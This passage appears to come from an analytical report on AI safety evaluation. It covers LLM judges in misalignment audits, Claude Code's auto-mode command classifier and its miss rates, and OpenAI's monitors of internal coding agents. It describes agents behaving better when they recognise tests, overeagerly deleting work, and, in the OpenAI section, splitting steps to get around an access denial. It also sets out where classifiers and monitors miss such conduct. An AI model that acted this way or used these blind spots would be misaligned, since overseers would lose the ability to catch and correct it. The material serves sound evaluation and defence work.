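The restriction makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias, because the true value will sometimes lie outside the range. On two data sets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that treat all cases alike. A version that set separate ranges for cases where the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. These improvements are useful but modest, and each new model needs a new set of human labels because the ranges come from labels on the model under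 test.

Sometimes it is simpler to have people read every transcript the judge flagged. In a set of 1,000 transcripts with 120 flags, a true rate of 8.2% and a recall of 0.90, they would confirm about 74 cases and dismiss 46. This removes the false positives, so 7.4% is a lower bound on the rate in that set. The judge would still have missed about eight cases among the 880 transcripts it cleared, and a random sample of 100 of these would contain only about one.

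### How many human labels a judge can save

Skipping these labels is unsafe even when a judge is known to agree with people most of the time, as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows. A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of cases can overstate one model's score by five points and understate another's by five. It therefore reliably ranks only models that differ by more than ten points, and leading models often differ by one or two.

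A developer therefore needs some human labels to remove the bias. In the method that Dorner and colleagues analyse, prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set and people label a small random part of it. If the judge reports 12% on the large set, and its rate on the small part is four points higher than the people's, the debiased estimate is 8%. This is correct on average whatever the judge's faults. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, as if the developer had collected more human labels. With ρ for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, and unlimited verdicts from the judge, n human labels are worth at most

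n / (1 − ρ²)

The paper's main theorem is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many transcripts it scores and whatever debiasing method is used.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a short calculation shows where the two comes from. Let e be the share of cases in which the model fails, g the share that the judge rejects, and c the share in which the model fails and the judge rejects. The judge makes e − c misses and g − c false rejections. If it errs at least as often as the model fails, then

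(e − c) + (g − c) ≥ e, and therefore c / g ≤ 1/2

At most half of the judge's rejections are right, so its precision is at most one half. If its verdicts are positively correlated with the truth, the squared correlation ρ² is at most precision times recall, so it is also at most one half.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge that grades it by answering the same questions also gets 90 right. In the most favourable case, they err on different questions, so the judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels are as informative as 180 would be without the judge. If they err on the same ten questions, the judge approves every answer and adds no information. If the judge erred on only two questions, both of which the model got right, 100 labels would be as informative as about 540 without it.

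In a safety evaluation, the model's "accuracy" is the share of transcripts in which it behaves well. If a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts, the limit therefore applies to every judge with an error rate of 2% or more. In the earlier example, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be as informative as slightly more than 200 human labels alone for the old model, but only about 117 for the new model, where the true misbehavior rate is 2.5% and the judge's false-positive rate is higher. As models get safer, judges become less useful for estimating misbehavior rates unless the judges improve faster.

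Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, the benchmark of chatbot conversations, gave smaller savings than the theoretical maximum. The savings exceeded a factor of two only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

The limit depends on assumptions that a developer can sometimes avoid. It applies to unbiased estimates that use human labels on a random sample. People who read mainly the flagged transcripts can learn more per label, though they still have to look for misses. The limit also assumes that nobody knows the judge's error rates on the new model in advance. Shen and colleagues prove that if r and f were known exactly, the judge's verdicts could replace many more human labels. With a ρ² of 0.15 and 100 judge-scored transcripts for each human-labelled one, the variance would fall by a factor of 16. The newest models take so much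 human labelling to evaluate mostly because developers have to find out how the judge errs on them. A developer who reuses last year's error rates skips that work by assuming the rates still hold.

### Judges that err together

Another common remedy is a jury, in which several judges score each transcript and the developer takes the majority or the average. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

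Yang, Hou and Yang tested this with repeated votes from the same judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). Their most quoted figures come from a small Qwen model on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, where one, three and five votes gave accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. These figures are an odd illustration because a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with independent votes. The measured correlations between errors are better evidence. They were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for a family of MiniMax models, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones.

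Yang, Hou and Yang predict a jury's accuracy by assuming that the probability of a correct vote varies from case to case according to a beta distribution. If the votes of a judge with 80% accuracy have a correlation of 0.7, their formula predicts that the majority of five votes would be right 80.7% of the time, compared with 94% if the votes were independent. The formula was usually within one percentage point of the accuracy they observed, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points. Mixing judges from different families also helped less than it would if their errors were independent. All four data sets concerned general answer quality, so correlations on safety transcripts may differ.

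A jury still reduces random variation. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores on repeated readings, whereas the Claude judges almost never did. Averaging would steady GPT-5's scores but would not correct a misunderstanding that recurs on every reading.

Judges can also share errors with the target. Five models served as both auditors and judges in Petri's pilot study of 14 targets, so Anthropic could check for favouritism. GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic treats this as slight evidence of bias. Those transcripts have no human labels, so GPT-5 may have been right about these three models and the other judges too harsh. The two Claude judges' scores were the most highly correlated of any pair, so including both on a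 panel adds fewer than two independent opinions.

Bloom's case study on self-preference tests models that must choose between options, one of which is their own. Among four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least, consistent with its system card. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when given more room to reason, mainly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. A developer can similarly try to avoid this conflict by not telling the judge which model produced a transcript, but a judge that prefers a familiar style would still be biased.

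### Changing the judge between measurements

Developers replace judge models that go out of date. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warned in 2023 that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise comparisons when the judge model changes. Safety audits report absolute scores, so a new judge can make a model look safer or more dangerous even when the model itself hasn't changed.

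A newer judge isn't reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang compared neighbouring versions within two model families on four data sets. Only two of the 18 upgrades produced an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and both were from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up.

Petri has changed too much for its averages to be compared over time. The pilot used 111 seeds and five judges, while Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, many of them rewritten, and three newer judges. Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation tools, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* rebuilds Bloom on Petri's auditor, target and judge.

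To compare models after switching judges, a developer can keep the old transcripts and rescore them with the new judge. If people have labelled some transcripts from both generations of models, the developer can tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or the models. Without those labels, rescoring only shows that the two judges' scores differ.

### When the target recognises the test

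Even if a judge scores every transcript correctly, the resulting rate can be misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of an audit's scenarios, a perfect judge will report a misbehaviour rate of 4%. The correction for judge error doesn't change this figure, because the judge made no errors. If a later model had the same tendencies but recognised 90% of the scenarios, it would score 1% and appear much safer.

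Simulated scenarios often contain clues that they are tests. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditor with real people's chats and found that the auditor used "curious" 233 times as often and wrote nearly six times as many questions. In Bloom's benchmark, three recent Claude models and Grok 4 repeatedly wrote that they seemed to be in a test.

Researchers can have the judge score such remarks and exclude the transcripts that contain them. When Gupta and colleagues excluded transcripts that looked unrealistic, invalid or like tests, the measured rate of self-preference rose slightly. But a target can recognise a test without mentioning it. The scenarios it recognises may also be the ones with the strongest temptation, so the remaining transcripts are not a random sample.

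Making the scenarios more realistic is a better approach. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that rejects implausible messages from the auditor before the target receives them, and Anthropic rewrote the existing seeds. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate of stated test awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the rewritten seeds alone. Anthropic has no firm evidence yet on how much unstated awareness fell.

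As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers found from the transcripts that this was likely because the opportunities for misconduct now came later and were surrounded by routine material, so some models missed them. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the drop for better behaviour.

Petri 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that runs the target model inside the software it would use in practice. Meridian Labs, which developed Dish with AISI's red team, says the target receives its real system prompt and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. Some clues that the scenario is a test will remain, because testing whether a model abuses unusual power requires giving it that power.

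### What a developer can delegate in an audit

Petri's general category of misaligned behaviour is not well defined, and Anthropic expects reasonable people to disagree about it. A narrower behaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, is much easier to define. The judge also has good evidence of whether it occurred, because it has access to the whole transcript and to what the scenario was testing. Neither the judge nor a human reader can see whether the target model believed the situation was real.

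A judge model can feasibly check conduct that is visible in the text. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom when the score depends on whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be able to tell.

The stability criterion fails most clearly, because the purpose of an audit is to examine a model that nobody has examined before. The alternative annotator test can show that a judge is a fair substitute for a person on past transcripts, but the judge's error rates on a new target are unknown until people label some of that target's transcripts. Independence is also doubtful when a company's own models act as auditor, judge and target. Audit scores are not normally a training signal, but a developer that keeps adjusting a model until its audit looks good is optimizing for the score.

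How much judge error is tolerable depends on how the score is used. When the judge sorts thousands of transcripts so that people can read the worst, a false alarm wastes some reading time, but any case the readers confirm is real, whatever the judge's error rates. It is reasonable to delegate this sorting now. A claim that a new model misbehaves in less than 1% of cases is much harder to support with a judge, because the judge's false positives can outnumber the real cases. If a release depends on such a claim, people have to label a random sample of the new model's transcripts, and the developer should publish the resulting confidence interval beside the rate.

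## Approving a coding agent's commands

A classifier that approves commands has to decide before each one runs on a real computer, whereas the judge in a safety audit scores what a model did in a simulation. A wrong approval can destroy someone's work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a safety classifier decides instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

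The classifier is mainly meant to stop agents that go too far while trying to help. Anthropic's log of such incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (lines of work stored on a shared server), and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and tuned the classifier to catch it, along with honest mistakes such as an agent assuming a shared resource is its own.

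### How auto mode reaches a decision

An action can pass through up to four steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
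3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model receives the same input again, reasons about it in writing and gives the final verdict.

The final step of this cascade adds little compute because few actions reach it and the model can reuse most of the filter's computation.

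After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running without a user.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion or disabling a security log. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

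### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent could use them to argue for a bad command. It left out the results because a web page or file might contain text written to manipulate whoever reads it. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

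When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when given only the commands, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The chosen design withholds information that the classifier needs to judge some commands. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. The classifier never receives the list of jobs, so it cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it, or whose job it was.

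Delegation between agents creates a similar problem. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second agent, the second agent's record contains the first agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so everything in that instruction looks authorised. The classifier therefore also checks the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's own words.

### Error rates at each stage

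Anthropic measured the fast filter and the complete cascade on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | false-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can clear a false alarm, but it cannot recover a dangerous action that the filter let through. With f₁ and m₁ for the filter's false-positive and miss rates, and f₂ and m₂ for the reasoning stage's rates on the cases it receives, the rates for the cascade are

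- false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂
- miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Solving these for the reasoning stage gives f₂ = 0.4 / 8.5, or about 5%, and m₂ = (0.17 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066), or about 11%. Of the actions it receives, this stage therefore clears about 95% of the false alarms and wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions.

Most users would probably accept that trade-off. In a session with 100 harmless actions that need a verdict, the filter alone would wrongly block eight or nine, while the cascade would wrongly block 0.4 on average. If the cascade's errors were independent, two thirds of such sessions would have no false blocks.

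The miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. If 17% is 9 of 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs. The 52 cases are also all actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

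In the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which contains proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the history of the shared branch. The request does not cover an action with those consequences. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

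### People and the classifier on the same commands

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in the March figures and 97% in the August figures. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. To measure how well people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the computer.

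The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the person alone caught 6, which is enough to fill in the other two cells:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

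If these testers had reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 it missed, raising the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise.

The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

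These results are strong evidence that people who approve commands one after another miss most of the dangerous ones, but weaker evidence about how developers would do on their own projects. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and the testers worked in an unfamiliar codebase where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Each tester faced a single planted command, and the study counted catches but not false alarms.

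More importantly, the planted command was obviously dangerous, and no tester had asked for anything like it. The study therefore measured vigilance, which people are bad at. Testers had no chance to use their main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what they meant by their own request.

### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using the scale from 0 to 10. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

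These are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing the risk of the two modes also requires knowing how often each is flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Users also choose their own mode, and those who work on production systems may be more likely to keep manual approval.

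Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the hardened version, so some of the gain could come from blocking more commands overall.

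Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether text planted in web pages and other content could redirect the agent. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded against the three Claude models tested. But even with the approval checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance left almost nothing for the classifier to catch.

### When the request is ambiguous

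Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and varied how specific each request was, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerned a development or a production system. Each simulated computer also held items with similar names that the user had not authorised the agent to touch. A fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and the system determined which items each request covered.

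Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones (with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%) and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. The counts differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
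| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All tasks | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Overall, auto mode blocked authorised and unauthorised actions equally often, so a block did not indicate whether the user had permitted the action. It did distinguish them when the task was to cancel jobs. Using auto mode instead of no approval raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, a difference of four tasks in 128, which could easily be chance.

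Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the file where the simulated system kept its records. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions and needed no approval because the file was in the project folder. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

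Ji and colleagues used a Claude model to label the actions. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The larger limits are that they tested one agent on four artificial tasks, using the version of auto mode current in April 2026.

### Danger and consent

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ. A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a classifier misses 11% of plainly dangerous commands, as in the study with paid testers, and 70% of ambiguous ones. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, its overall miss rate is

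0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 70% = 16.9%

The match with Anthropic's figure isn't meaningful, because the tests used different versions and different kinds of cases. The results do show that a classifier's miss rate can be 11%, 17% or 70%, depending on the share of cases where the right decision depends on consent.

Ji and colleagues' comparison of development and production systems suggests that the classifier was responding to danger. It blocked more actions on production systems but was no better at telling which ones the user had permitted. The share of unauthorised actions it blocked rose from 12% on development systems to 25% on production systems, but the share of authorised actions it blocked rose even more, from 9% to 35%.

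*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was designed to separate danger from consent. Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions, two authorised and two not, that differ only in the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be valid while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once someone has revoked it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the versions right.

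Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with a fixed list of harmful content, approved every authorised request in the 160 test cases, but it also approved 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund isn't harmful content, so the classifier had no basis for rejecting one. Two other systems, a general Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, were given a written authorisation policy and judged all 160 cases correctly.

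Language models can therefore judge consent well when the permission is written out and they can see it. In auto mode, it is often the case that the user's request leaves the scope open and the classifier doesn't receive the list of jobs that would show which one belongs to the user. A clearer request or access to that list would probably help more than a better model.

The same experiments show why a count of blocked actions can mislead. When a smaller Qwen model had to write a structured review with its findings, it let no forbidden operation through, but it also completed only 10 of the 80 authorised operations. Most of its replies were in a format that the software could not read, and every unreadable reply blocked the operation. When the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, it completed 71 of the 80 and still let nothing forbidden through.

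### Showing the approver what a command does

A command's text may not reveal its effects even when the user's wishes are clear. Running "make clean" normally deletes temporary files such as build output, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, so in some projects it may also delete source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built an approver called Caper that runs the command before judging it. It works as follows:

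1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works, with its network access switched off.
2. It runs the command there, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a report of a few kilobytes that covers changed files, reads of passwords or other secrets, and attempts to connect to the network.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

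The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. The approver's results depended heavily on the information it received:

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
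| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0% |

Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm as much as observing them did, but false blocks were unchanged because the approver still could not tell a dangerous tool from its harmless counterpart. The last row looks best because no user in these tasks wanted a file destroyed, so the approver had little need for the conversation. If a user made an ambiguous request to delete something, the approver would need the conversation to decide what the user meant.

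Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both approvers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 62.7% and 14.8% figures are not error rates for auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

The extra checking added only about half a second per approved command, but it made the agent finish less work. On SABER, the agent completed 57.4% of tasks safely with no approver and 48.6% with Caper, mainly because the agent declined or stopped to ask more often with Caper.

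The method's main limitation is that it cannot undo effects outside the container. An email, a payment or a cancelled job on a shared cluster would be final before the approver reached a verdict, so Caper blocks the connection and reports only the attempt. Consent often matters most for these actions. Wu and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work and ran each task only once.

### Which approvals to hand over

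Approving commands is reasonable to delegate when the action is routine and recoverable. Many of the actions a classifier should block are well defined, such as deleting files outside the project, and false alarms do little harm because a blocked agent usually finds another way. Human approval is also a poor alternative. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all approval switched off, according to Anthropic's August figures, and people who did review commands caught few of the dangerous ones. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for users who skip approval, and arguably a step back for those who examine every action carefully.

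The criterion of visible evidence is most often unmet. The classifier may not receive the list of jobs, the contents of the program that a command runs, or an edit to a project file. Developers can fix part of this, as Anthropic did when it added information about repositories, and as Caper does for local effects. But they can't supply a decision the user never made, so if a request could cover three jobs or thirty, the right response is to ask the user.

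Labels are also scarce. When a user rejects a command, the developer gets a label without extra work, but auto mode removes most chances to reject one. The 52 overeager actions had to be collected from real sessions, and narrowing the interval of 9% to 30% will take many more, including a sample of actions that the classifier approved.

Retries can also weaken the check, even without an attacker. A blocked agent learns the reason and can try again, with three attempts before a person has to step in. Each attempt adds to the chance of a miss, as it does when an attacker retries a refused request. At a 17% miss rate, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets through, though many retries will be safer than the original.

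Adding another reviewer can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block many authorised requests. When Jing and colleagues used gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer after the larger Qwen model on 1,215 requests from real permission systems, it overturned Qwen's one wrong approval but also rejected 171 authorised requests that Qwen had approved.

A miss rate between 9% and 30% is too high for the classifier to be the only protection for a production database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation suggests manual approval for sensitive work.

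That advice is sound only if the review differs from the one the paid testers gave. Users reject 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few larger decisions. Claude Code lets users require a prompt before a particular tool runs, in any mode. A team could require prompts for production deployments and database changes, leave routine commands to the classifier, and block irreversible actions entirely.

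## Watching a company's own agents for misaligned behaviour

Auto mode's classifier judges a coding agent's actions one at a time, mostly against a list of things to block. A company that runs large numbers of its own agents also wants to know whether any of them is deceiving people, evading a restriction or collecting access nobody gave it. Such misbehaviour can spread over many steps that each look harmless. Nobody can list all its forms in advance, and the worst may occur once in millions of sessions or may not have occurred yet.

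### Why machine learning did poorly at intrusion detection

Computer security faced a similar problem long before language models. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies rarely used machine learning to find break-ins on their networks, even though researchers had published many such detectors and similar methods worked well for spam and product recommendations. Many of the detectors learned what normal traffic looked like and flagged whatever departed from it. But learned systems are better at recognising more of what they have already seen than at finding something new. Sommer and Paxson also named several features of the task that made it harder:

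- Errors are costly. A poor book recommendation does little harm, but every false alarm takes an analyst's time, and one missed intrusion can do serious damage.
- Labelled examples are scarce, partly because companies keep their traffic private.
- Normal traffic varies so much that harmless activity often looks unusual.
- Unusual activity isn't necessarily harmful. A detector may flag a large transfer at 3 a.m. without indicating whether it is a theft or a backup. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.

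Language models have narrowed the semantic gap the most. A monitor that reads an agent's instructions, reasoning and commands can recognise that the transfer is a backup an employee asked for. Varied traffic is also less of a problem, because the monitor doesn't need the company's own records to learn what normal work looks like. The monitor can still misjudge an agent whose assignment resembles an attack. In a cybersecurity evaluation, for example, the agent is supposed to break into a particular machine and misbehaves if it breaks into a different one.

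False alarms still take people's time, and labelled examples of the worst misbehaviour are even scarcer than in network security, which had a long record of real break-ins.

### OpenAI's monitor of March 2026

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI had been running on its own coding agents for five months. The agents could use some company systems and read the code behind their own safeguards. The monitor, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Thinking, looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules.

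The monitor read the whole record of a session, including the user's messages and the agent's chain of thought, commands and results. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it categorised any suspicious case, rated its severity and alerted people to investigate. It covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local setups.

Over the five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Staff testing the monitor triggered many of these. No real session received the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan.

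A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. So, at least at this level of severity, the monitor avoided the unmanageable number of false alarms that can occur when harm is rare.

Some alerts also led to improvements. In one session, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction. It split its work into small steps so that no single step looked suspicious, and only later switched to an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour, and rewording them made similar incidents rarer. A classifier that judged each command separately could easily have missed the pattern.

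The absence of top-severity alerts is harder to interpret. Let N be the expected number of such sessions in the five months and r the monitor's recall on them. The monitor would then raise N × r alerts on average. If it raises none, the 95% upper bound on N × r is about 3, so

N < 3 / r

With perfect recall, the result would rule out more than about three such sessions, but with 10% recall there could have been up to about 30. The monitor's actual recall is unknown because OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

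### Why matching employee reports doesn't measure the miss rate

The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is weak evidence that its miss rate is zero, because the reports are not a random sample of all misbehaviour. Employees report what they notice, and conspicuous misbehaviour is also the easiest kind for a monitor to catch.

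Suppose there are 200 misbehaving sessions, with these invented numbers:

| | Conspicuous | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving sessions | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The monitor flags all 20 sessions that employees reported, but misses 120 (60%) of the 200 it should have flagged. Even if the 20 reports were a random sample, flagging all of them would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%.

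A better test is to have people who didn't build the monitor stage misbehaviour in otherwise ordinary sessions, hide it to varying degrees and count how much the monitor catches. The resulting miss rate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour they thought of.

To find kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on a predefined list, a developer needs a different signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose misbehaviour from users' responses. For example, a user might complain that the model changed a file it said it would leave alone. This method can find problems nobody had defined, but it helps little when the user doesn't notice that anything went wrong.

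### The four layers of October 2026

In October, OpenAI described a much larger system. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, and NDTV Profit set out its four layers:

1. Activation probes screen the agent model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms. It is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of what they clear.
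2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads further back, checks what the task or evaluation was for, and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
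4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs, system data and earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

Training runs of the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

The last layer is the most important addition since March, because a network log records a connection even if the agent's chain of thought leaves it out.

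Agents in this process can act without waiting for a monitor's approval. In training, OpenAI also leaves the reward of a flagged sample unchanged, because penalising it could teach the model to hide its misconduct. The system therefore limits damage more than it prevents it. For the two streams that skip the probes, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving to checks no more than 30 minutes apart, and high-priority alerts usually reach staff within another 15 minutes. Under that schedule, an agent that misbehaves just after a check could continue for about 45 minutes before a person hears of it. Staff could still interrupt an intrusion that takes a day, but they would be too late to stop a deletion.

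False alarms also affect which alerts can page staff at any hour. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described "universal monitoring for misalignment that pages humans" for all tool-using work with Astra, its new flagship model. By the end of October, according to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training could page someone at any hour. Other alerts were limited to working hours, and OpenAI had switched off paging for internal Codex traffic because there were too many false alarms to keep it on everywhere. Sommer and Paxson's point about the serious consequences of errors evidently still applies. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

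### What the monitors covered in July

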